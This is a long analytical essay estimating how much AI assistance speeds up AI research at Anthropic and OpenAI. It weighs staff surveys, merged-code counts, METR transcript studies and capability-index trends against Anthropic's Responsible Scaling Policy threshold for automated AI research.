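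Like the developers whom AI slowed down, however, these researchers are highly skilled and work on large codebases that they know well. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of tasks that involve writing code for the systems that run finished models. The open-source trials also did not cover work other than coding, which takes up much of researchers' time.

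The survey covers other work, but it also has a sampling problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many of the other respondents came through METR's contacts. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire. METR doesn't know how much this affected the medians.

OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. This allows a rough comparison with METR's survey. If 60% of the team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the parallel labor speedup is 1/0.6, or about 1.7x. Taking the square root, as the AI Futures Model does, gives a serial speedup of 1.3x. The result is no higher than what METR's volunteers reported, even though OpenAI asked half a year later, when the models were better and used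 much more heavily. The trade was also hypothetical, so the researchers' answers may contain the same errors of perception.

Redwood Research had suggested that a third party should survey and interview people inside AI companies, and METR has since come close to doing so. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with key staff and saw Anthropic's internal surveys. According to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, staff reported dramatic uplift, which METR found hard to interpret, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR advises companies that run such surveys to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or people who study productivity, who may judge an employee's gain better than the employee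 does.

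## Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic publishes some of its survey results, mostly in system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that it releases with its models. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the typical answer rose from 1.25x to about 4x. Taken at face value, these answers imply a very high starting speedup and a very fast trend, but Anthropic surveyed different people, and different numbers of them, each time.

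### From 1.25x to 4x

Anthropic had already surveyed its staff while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were its best models, for a study of how AI was changing their jobs. The surveys in the system cards have the narrower purpose of helping the company judge how close a new model is to automating AI research.

| Model | Date | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Heavy users of Claude Code | Median 1.25x |
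| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 staff | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 130 staff from research teams | Median about 4x |

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic surveyed staff who relied heavily on Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 also included a staff survey. For Opus 4.6, the survey went beyond "superusers", and the 16 people who answered reported productivity gains of 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x). Anthropic called these results more modest than those of its previous surveys. The Sonnet 4.5 figure was lower, so Anthropic can't have meant that survey. If all 16 people gave an estimate, the single answer of 8x raised the mean from about 2.15x to 2.5x.

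The 4x figure first appeared in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had asked technical staff how productive they were with the model compared with having no AI at all. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean, which a few very large answers affect less than they would an ordinary mean, was "on the order of 4×". In June, Anthropic described a March poll of 130 employees from across its research teams, in which the median was also about 4x. This is almost certainly the same survey, because the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the poll's method, and Greenblatt says that card gives more detail on the April figure. The two figures therefore don't confirm each other, but their agreement does show that a few extreme answers didn't produce the result.

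The June account also gave the survey question. Staff estimated how much output they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This restriction is meant to exclude Cadillac tasks.

That makes 4x a very strong claim. For the old work to go four times as fast, AI must cut the time it takes by three quarters. Faster coding alone could not do that for a researcher who spends half the day on other work. AI would also have to speed up the analysis, planning and meetings, or the researcher would have to shift heavily toward work that AI does well. Yet when Anthropic asked 18 people about the model's strengths and limitations, the weaknesses they reported included research taste, checking its own work, following instructions and managing itself through ambiguous, week-long tasks.

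### How Anthropic asked

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic was using it as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, rather than how much uplift it provided. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

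Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input to deciding whether Opus 4.6 had reached a higher risk level. The key table was labeled as covering abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this framing could nudge people toward understating the model's abilities. Five of the 16 participants still chose a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of them had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based this view on its own tests and months of public use.

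For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 staff members a similar question but skipped the follow-up conversations. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers, as they had before.

In the published results, belief in replacement rose from none of 16 people to five of 18. In people's first answers, it hardly changed, going from five of 16 to five of 18, while the median uplift in the productivity surveys doubled. The samples are too small to show that nothing changed, but a forecaster who saw only the published results would think that both measures had risen sharply.

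METR's more general worry was that staff are poor judges of how AI affects their work. In its 2025 trial, developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. This kind of misjudgment would tend to make uplift estimates too high, whereas the framing of the Opus 4.6 survey would make estimates of the model's abilities too low. The two errors affect answers to different questions, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

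### The 2x threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for automated AI research. As quoted in Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a model meets the threshold if it could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). A model can also meet it if there is "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research. The usual example is a doubling of the pace, or roughly two years of progress in one.

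The doubling has to come from AI. Doubling progress by hiring more people or buying more chips doesn't count, because the policy is about the feedback loop. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in that loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. It also says that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling either headcount or hourly productivity.

The acceleration condition matters because AI could speed up research a great deal without replacing senior staff. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyze the results while people choose the research direction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had based its argument mainly on the model's inability to fully automate research, and METR objected that this did not rule out a dramatic acceleration.

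By April, Anthropic was addressing the acceleration condition directly. It took the 4x figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience of the model, but argued that progress remained below the threshold because promising ideas still have to be tested in large experiments. Its best estimate was that the observed uplift multiplied overall progress by less than 2x, and that doubling progress would require roughly ten times as much uplift.

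Experience also gave some evidence that staff can misjudge the model's contributions. In the first weeks of internal use, employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller or of a different kind than people had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company notes that it checked only positive claims, so it would have missed any contribution that staff underrated. Still, research staff misjudged particular pieces of work within weeks of seeing them, and the uplift survey required a much harder judgment about everything they did.

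Anthropic also makes a weaker argument, that even if AI had sped up the work that produced Mythos Preview, the help would have come from earlier models and so would not count against Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt thinks the opposite follows, because if earlier, less capable models had already caused a large acceleration, we should expect Mythos Preview to cause a larger one.

### Greenblatt's objections and estimates

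Greenblatt's main complaint, in the April essay for Redwood Research, was that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4x meant. The system card did not include the wording of the question or indicate how long people had thought about their answers. It was also unclear whether the company believed the number, because "We take this seriously" could mean that Anthropic thinks its staff are four times as productive, or only that it did not ignore the survey.

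The meaning of the 4x figure matters because a true 4x serial labor speedup would be radical enough to shorten Greenblatt's forecasts by years. The figure was also almost the only direct public evidence about acceleration at Anthropic, and it concerned an unreleased model, so outsiders could not check it by using the model.

Greenblatt was equally skeptical of the factor of ten. If Anthropic meant that a doubling needs a 40x serial labor speedup, it must be using a model of AI progress much less alarming than the public ones, and Greenblatt wanted the company to publish that model or let a third party review it privately. The system card compares the requirement with "what we observe", and the only observed uplift it reports is 4x. If Anthropic had quietly discounted the survey to a true uplift of 2x, the requirement would be 20x, close to the 21x that Greenblatt's conversion gives at the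 low end of its range for the importance of labor, and the disagreement would mostly disappear.

Greenblatt's own best guess in April was a serial labor speedup of about 1.55x for Anthropic's work as a whole and about 1.75x for research engineering alone. Greenblatt called both guesses imprecise and had little confidence in them. They are based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, and Greenblatt's impression was that employees who had thought carefully about the question would say something closer to 1.5x than to 4x. Greenblatt put the speedup from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 1.3x. On these numbers, the gain from AI nearly doubled in less than half a year, from 0.3 to 0.55, but from a much lower base than the surveys suggest.

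One commenter on the essay used Amdahl's law, applied to the company as a whole, to explain why the survey result was so far above 1.55x. Greenblatt agreed that bottlenecks matter but doubted that they explained most of the gap. The commenter also thought that people who have just received a much better model tend to think of the tasks that used to fill their days and now take minutes, and haven't yet noticed which tasks are holding them up instead. That would fit a survey taken in March about a model that Anthropic announced in April.

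Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also given a lower figure. In a February 2026 podcast interview, he put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months before. If he meant overall progress, this converts to a serial labor speedup of roughly 1.45x to 1.6x by Greenblatt's method. The median answer in that month's staff survey was 2x. Amodei spoke before the Mythos Preview survey, so his estimate doesn't directly contradict the 4x figure, but an increase from about 1.5x to 4x in a month or so would be remarkable.

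### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic answered some of the complaints in the system card for Opus 4.7, also from April, which gave more information about the Mythos Preview survey. Greenblatt thanked the company for it. The system card also reported a longer set of questions about what Mythos Preview could do. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most respondents did not expect the model to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, but they were almost evenly divided on whether it would manage ambiguous week-long tasks.

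In the June essay, Anthropic clarified that it expected the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower" than 4x. Many respondents might not have thought carefully about biases or about subtleties in the question, and METR's research had shown that developers can overestimate their gains. Anthropic still found the general picture plausible, and thought that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

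The new wording resolves part of Greenblatt's complaint. The March question was about output on familiar kinds of projects, which differs from a serial labor speedup. People who answered 4x may have meant that they finished four times as many experiments or tools, without believing that the company gained as much from its AI as it would from having staff who did everything four times as fast.

Anthropic did not repeat the survey for Opus 4.8 in May, and said in the model's system card that future assessments would focus on more direct measurements of acceleration and researcher uplift. In June, the card for Claude Mythos 5 described such measurements only in outline. Anthropic combines staff estimates of productivity with records of their AI use and output, and keeps most of the results private for competitive reasons. It judged that AI was speeding up work meaningfully, and substantially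 on well-specified tasks, but that this was "well short of" a sustained doubling of overall progress caused by AI. AI helped mostly with carrying out engineering rather than with research judgment. Neither the June essay nor the June card explained the factor of ten. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Outsiders therefore have to take the "well short" claim largely on trust. Even METR, which has seen internal surveys, found the reported uplift hard to interpret.

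### Comparing the surveys

Comparing the medians for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is more defensible than comparing the means, because the means were calculated differently. The 2.52x for Opus 4.6 is an ordinary mean, pulled up by an answer of 8x, while the 4x for Mythos Preview in the April card is a geometric mean. One commenter divided 4x by 2.52x and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better for productivity. The median reported uplift doubled, but this comparison is also uncertain. The Opus 4.6 survey had 16 respondents, compared with 130 for Mythos Preview. Since those 16 gave answers between 1.3x and 8x, a different 16 could easily have produced a median of 1.7x or 2.5x.

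The Sonnet 4.5 figure came from heavy users, who would normally report larger gains than their colleagues, a pattern METR found in its own survey. A poll of all research staff in September 2025 might therefore have produced a median lower than 1.25x, so the change in who answered probably hides some of the rise in reported uplift. Reported uplift very likely grew, but how fast is less clear. The growth trend that the AI Futures Project later drew from these surveys is reliable only if the changes in sample and wording had little effect.

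Reported uplift may also rise by a different amount than actual uplift. If staff always overestimated by the same factor, the error would cancel out in the ratio between two surveys, but nobody has tested whether that factor stays constant. It could easily grow as agents take over more of the work, because staff would have less recent experience of doing that work by hand and less idea of how long it would take.

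METR (2026) ran a survey at about the same time, and its medians were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. Anthropic's question falls between the two, because it asked about output but tried to exclude work that people would not otherwise have done. If Anthropic's 4x were purely a speed figure, and the ratio of value to speed were the same as in METR's survey, its staff's value uplift would be between about 1.9x and 2.7x. This adjustment probably overcorrects for Cadillac tasks, which the question's wording had already partly excluded, and it doesn't correct for people misjudging their own speed.

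OpenAI's nearest equivalent, a question about trading headcount for coding agents, produced a much lower number. The median answer was to give up 40% of the team, but someone who believed that AI multiplied the team's output by four should be willing to give up at least three quarters. This doesn't show that Anthropic gets more from its AI, because the companies, models and months all differ. People may also name smaller numbers when the question makes them picture losing their colleagues.

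## Estimates from code output and work records

AI companies also keep records of the code their staff produce and the work they hand to AI. These records don't depend on anyone's impression of their own speed, but a forecaster still has to decide what the recorded work was worth.

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much finished code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked on their own for longer. Elsewhere the essay gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which would include a year of growth, but most readers have taken it to be the flat years. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly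 an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

In July, Kwa tried to work out how large the true gain could be.

### From eight times the code to 2.83x

Kwa wanted the serial labor speedup, which the note calls "researcher uplift". Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps them with nothing else, and a line of code is worth as much as it was before. With a Cobb-Douglas function for the value of a researcher's work, the calculation is short:

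researcher uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Each researcher in the ten-person team used to finish four pieces of code and four of analysis a day. With eight times the code, each finishes 32 pieces of code and still four of analysis. By the earlier formula, their combined output is √(32 × 4) ≈ 11.3, or 2.83 times the original 4.

The coding share of one half is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it. If coding took a third of researchers' time, the uplift would be 2x, and if it took 60%, about 3.5x. The estimate also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made everything else 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

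### Why substitutability hardly matters at eightfold output

Cobb-Douglas also fixes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of analysis, and nobody knows the right value for AI research. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with a CES function. The elasticity σ here is between code and a researcher's other work, not between labor and compute. If researchers always divide their time in the best way, two equations hold:

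U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

U is the researcher uplift, β the share of time spent coding before AI, g the coding uplift per hour, and M the increase in code output. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, each value of σ leaves only one possible g and one possible U. (At σ = 1 the equations reduce to the Cobb-Douglas case.)

| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
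|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers shift most of their day to coding. Part of the eightfold output then comes from longer hours, so AI must have made each hour of coding only 4.8 times as productive. But a given coding speedup adds more to research, because code can replace analysis. If code and analysis are complements, researchers cut back on coding once they have enough code. To produce eight times as much code in about a third of the coding time, they must be coding 23 times as fast. The extra code adds less to research, but they gain many hours for the analysis that was holding them up.

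The two effects cancel almost exactly when output rises by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is close to the 8x in METR's interactive chart *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*. In that chart, the uplift stays within 3% of 2.83x for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2.

Code output is more informative than coding speed because it also reflects how people chose to spend their time. If a forecaster knew only that coding was eight times as fast per hour, the same equations would give an overall speedup anywhere from 2.2x at an elasticity of 0.5 to 4.5x at an elasticity of 2. Code output also rules out some elasticities. If code and other work were perfect complements, sensible researchers would at most double their code, however fast they could write it.

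AI probably speeds up writing throwaway scripts more than writing code for a large training run, where mistakes are expensive. Kwa accounted for this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds that complement each other. In this model, the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so an 8x speedup on scripts would mean a 2x speedup on critical code. Counting lines weights both kinds equally, so much of the eightfold increase could be low-stakes code that adds little. The uplift falls to 2.33x if low-stakes code used to take 90% of coding time, and to 2.66x if it took 30%. Kwa rejects shares outside that range. At 10%, for example, AI would have to speed up low-stakes code about 139-fold.

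### Wordy code, unneeded code and coding for fun

All of these results assume that a line of code of a given kind is worth as much as it was before 2025. But AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and added about 1.83 times as many lines on the tasks with AI (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code has become longer by the same factor, real output has risen 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x.

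That factor is based on few people and old models. With the trial's other measure, 47% more lines per hour of predicted work, output would be up 5.4-fold, and the simple square root would give 2.33x. One commenter on the forum version of the note guessed that AI writes 50% to 100% more lines than people, counting explanatory comments and unnecessary tests. Someone replied that the factor could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.5 and suggested an easy test: have an AI delete as many useless lines as it can from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does.

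Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the total by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the baseline. Output per person then rose to 5.8 times the baseline in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones. This is a good argument about the growth from 2.5x to 8x, but it doesn't cover the initial rise to 2.5x. If wordiness accounted for all of that rise, real output would have grown only 3.2-fold, and the square root would be 1.79x. Kwa also concedes that code may get more bloated as people lose the time to read it.

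Some of the new code comes from Cadillac tasks. Staff at METR, for example, have used AI to make a diagram of every dependency between the tasks in a project. A CES function already allows for some of this, since each extra piece of code adds less than the last. Kwa also argues that such code can't be worthless. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on it. If they spend their time sensibly, an hour spent producing it with AI is worth at least an hour spent writing core code by hand. The code must therefore be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as core code that takes equally long to write by hand, though this is a low floor. Kwa thinks the uplift would fall below 2x only if AI were speeding people up more than 20-fold on code that is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code.

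However, people may not spend their time sensibly. Directing an AI can be more fun than the work it replaces, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using AI even though it slowed them down. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code. A commenter replied that code is still an engineer's most visible output, and that much of Anthropic's new code is probably for products such as Claude Code. Writing product code makes sense for a company that wants customers, but it does little for research.

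The same commenter identified what seems to be the main disagreement. Kwa trusts that researchers allocate their time well and concludes that the extra code must be valuable. Someone who starts out doubting that so much extra code could be valuable will instead conclude that researchers are allocating their time badly, and the line count is consistent with both conclusions.

### Kwa's estimate and Rush's objection

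Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5x. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa inferred too much from a single metric. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. The square root of that is 1.58x, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x.

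Under Greenblatt's conversion, Kwa's 2.5x would multiply the overall pace of AI progress by 1.44, and Rush's numbers would multiply it by about 1.19. The feedback loop would therefore start with a gain of 44% under Kwa's estimate, more than twice the roughly 19% under Rush's, and the whole difference comes from judgments about code that only Anthropic can inspect.

Rush was also more worried than Kwa about which people the average includes. Anthropic divides its code output by the number of people who contributed any code in the previous twelve months. The average would fall if salespeople started to code and rise if occasional coders stopped. It is also a poor measure of the median researcher's output, since a few people running many agents could account for much of the growth.

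### Forty-five times the code

Anthropic has since disclosed that average daily code per engineer from July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai's article on the company's filing for its share offering. When Kwa extended the earlier trend, it reached only a little over 10x by the end of June.

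The square root of 45 is 6.7, and Greenblatt's conversion would turn a 6.7x researcher uplift into an overall speedup of about 2.2x, above Anthropic's 2x threshold. But at this level of output the effects no longer cancel, so the uplift depends heavily on the elasticity. Kwa's equations give 3.7x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 12.2x at an elasticity of 2. The 3.7x result would require people to code 550 times as fast as they did before AI, which is hard to believe.

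It seems more likely that lines of code no longer track the value of research even roughly, or that the two figures count different things. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a code "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Rai reports that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. With agents running on that scale, staff can generate enormous amounts of code without thinking much about whether they need it. Forecasters should be very reluctant to put 45x into a formula that gave a reasonable answer for 8x.

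According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, on a scale that Epoch AI developed. This figure is of little help in setting the starting speedup, because forecasters can't convert a share of work into a speedup any more reliably than they can convert a share of code.

### Time saved in METR's transcripts

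Transcripts of people working with AI allow a more direct estimate, because they record how long a person spent on each task. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff, all from January 2026. METR used an AI model to estimate, from a condensed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results without AI. It instructed the model to exclude failed and abandoned work, and time spent setting up the agents. METR measured the time people actually spent by counting each ten-minute window in which a person typed a message, and counted a window only once if that person was directing several agents.

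Dividing the first time by the second gave factors from 2.1x for one person to 11.6x for another, with a median of 3.9x. Allowing for day-to-day variation, the range was about 1.5x to 13x. The person at 11.6x used Claude Code for about eleven hours a day and ran more than two agents at once on average, often with ten or more sessions open. People who ran more agents at once generally saved more time. METR's randomized trials, in which developers did one task at a time, could have missed this kind of gain.

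The judge's estimates are imprecise and probably too high. When METR compared them with 34 human estimates, they were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually higher. When several staff estimated their own speedup at the end of a day, every answer was lower than the figure from the transcripts. The judge's estimates also assumed a general "experienced engineer", whereas people tend to do the work they are fastest at.

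These factors apply only to work done with Claude Code. The median user spent about two hours a day on it, on 11 days of the month. If AI made no difference to the other six hours of an eight-hour day, the day's work would have taken 13.7 hours without AI. That is a speedup of 1.7x on those days and a smaller one over the whole month.

### Why time saved overstates value

Even a perfect judge would give only an upper bound on the overall speedup, because these factors are speedups on the tasks people do now, with AI. If AI makes a researcher's tasks four times as fast, the same researcher without AI could do them all given four times as many hours, and could probably use some of those hours better. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the bound for people who allocate their time well and for whom doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

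The true value can be far below the bound. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes, though clearly useful, were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. A time-based measure counts all four years. Cunningham and Whitfill show that this overstatement has no limit for Cadillac tasks.

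People often use AI for tasks they would not have done without it. In a sample of eight code changes from one person at METR, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated manual time. In the transcript with the largest time saving (196x), someone used two messages to have an agent evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this would take a human 13 hours, but a person without AI might well have tried three of the tools and picked one.

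Weighting the savings by what people did before AI may not remove this bias, though in principle it should. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They used a standard list of occupational tasks and an 80% time saving on the tasks for which people use Claude. But each task on the list covers many smaller jobs, and METR thinks people bring Claude the ones it does fastest. The 80% saving therefore probably doesn't hold for the rest, and the 17% estimate is more likely too high than too low.

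The bound is "soft" for a person's work as a whole because the transcripts don't cover help from other AI tools. If those tools saved even more time, the total could exceed the figure for Claude Code, though METR doubts this was true of its seven staff.

### Days with more than a day's work at OpenAI

Epoch AI adapted METR's method to public records. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an open codebase, so anyone can see who changed what and when. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors from April 2025 to June 2026. For every change they merged, three AI models estimated how long one experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, spread those hours over the days the contributor worked on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

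By the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of these days contained at least 24 hours of estimated work, more than anyone could do by hand without sleeping. The share had been 2% a year earlier, but that was only two days out of 101, and it was lower still in the two quarters that followed. The rise began in 2026, as it did most sharply at Anthropic:

| Quarter | Anthropic: code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Codex: days with 12 or more hours of estimated work | Codex: days with 24 or more hours |
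|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5x | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8x | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 8.0x | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The trend in estimated hours is more reliable than the level. The three models ranked changes in nearly the same order, but for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so a "24-hour" day could easily be a 12-hour one. Epoch AI also can't calculate a speedup because it doesn't know how long anyone worked. In the latest quarter, 75% of days came to less than 12 hours of estimated work, which would be a speedup of under 1.5x for someone who spent eight hours on Codex. Some contributors surely spent part of the day on other things, so their real speedup could have been higher.

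The Codex data help with one doubt about Anthropic's figure, which is that the code may just be wordier. Epoch AI instructed the models to judge a change by its difficulty, not its length, so wordier code is unlikely to explain the rise at OpenAI. Extra work of little value could still explain much of the rise, because a difficult change takes just as long to write by hand whether or not anyone needed it.

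## Whether the measured pace of AI progress shows a speedup

Trials, surveys and code records start with people's work, so a forecaster still has to estimate how much that work adds to AI progress. A forecaster can also start with measured progress. If AI is speeding up research, measures of AI capability should rise faster than expected from the growth of compute and staff.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on a capability index while its compute and research staff grew at steady rates. If compute and staff keep growing at those rates but the models start to gain 18 points a year, progress is 1.2 times as fast, and AI assistance is an obvious candidate for the cause. This comparison measures the overall speedup directly, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess a labor exponent.

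If AI progress gets faster, it is hard to tell how much of the speedup comes from AI assistance. AI companies enlarge their training runs, hire researchers and adopt new training methods in the same months as their AI gets better at research, and any of these can speed up progress. AI assistance could also be speeding up research even if the measured pace stays the same. If good ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without it.

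### Faster progress before AI could help much

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested four measures of AI capability for acceleration. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and compared how well they predicted later scores not used in the fitting. Three measures had clearly accelerated: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit for these was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

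The fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated their training on work of this kind. (There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.)

The timing makes AI assistance an unlikely cause of the speedup. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Companies also began to use more compute for each answer. The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

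METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its method in January 2026, a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. If AI assistance alone had caused that change, it would have had to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. By Greenblatt's conversion, that would require a serial labor speedup of about 5x. Yet the median respondent in METR's survey recalled an uplift of only 1.3x as late as March 2025.

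The post instead credited reinforcement learning and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase that share very quickly by moving compute from elsewhere. Once reinforcement learning uses half, its compute can't grow much faster than the company's total training compute. The effect of AI assistance, by contrast, should keep growing as the models improve.

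In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, the same rate as in the earlier post. The slowdown hadn't come, perhaps because AI assistance had begun to replace fading gains from reinforcement learning, or perhaps because those gains hadn't faded yet. Time horizons alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The measurements showed no further acceleration either, although a trend fitted to several years of models would be slow to show one.

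### The Mythos Preview jump

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses internal as well as public tests. Until then, the models' scores had risen along a nearly straight line. At that pace, an eight-point gain would have taken about six months. Forecasting AI Futures' blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads Mythos Preview's score off Anthropic's chart as about 161, compared with 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier.

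The size of the apparent acceleration depends on where the new trend begins. If it begins with Opus 4.5, growth rose by a factor of 1.86, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it begins with Opus 4.6, growth rose by a factor of about 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, but the steeper slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people responsible confirmed in interviews with the company that they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic did not make the details public, though it gave outside reviewers more information. Such interviews can establish who had an important idea, but they are less good at detecting whether AI saved everyone a few hours a week on the related experiments.

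Even so, the uplift from earlier models was too small to explain the jump. Greenblatt's estimated 1.3x uplift from Opus 4.5 would make overall progress only 1.10 times as fast, and the 2x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Opus 4.6 would make it 1.31 times as fast. Todd reached a similar conclusion in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, even with Greenblatt's later, higher estimate of about 1.6x.

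Todd thought the jump was more likely to be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Anthropic had also been behind its competitors and might have caught up. When outsiders converted Mythos Preview's scores to Epoch AI's scale, the model was roughly on the trend for the whole industry. A commenter pointed out that the conversion uses Anthropic's own scores, so it compares Mythos Preview with other companies' models but doesn't measure it a second time.

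Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. That is consistent with a single large training run having caused Mythos Preview's departure from the trend. But it is weak evidence of how much Mythos Preview would speed up research, because Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before its staff had much time with Mythos Preview.

### Twice the old pace at Anthropic

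By the autumn, Mythos Preview looked less like an outlier. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to the findings that thezvi quotes, Anthropic's index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). From the public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and that progress then returned to the old rate, but the unreleased models didn't fit that pattern. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* dates three of them to between July and October.

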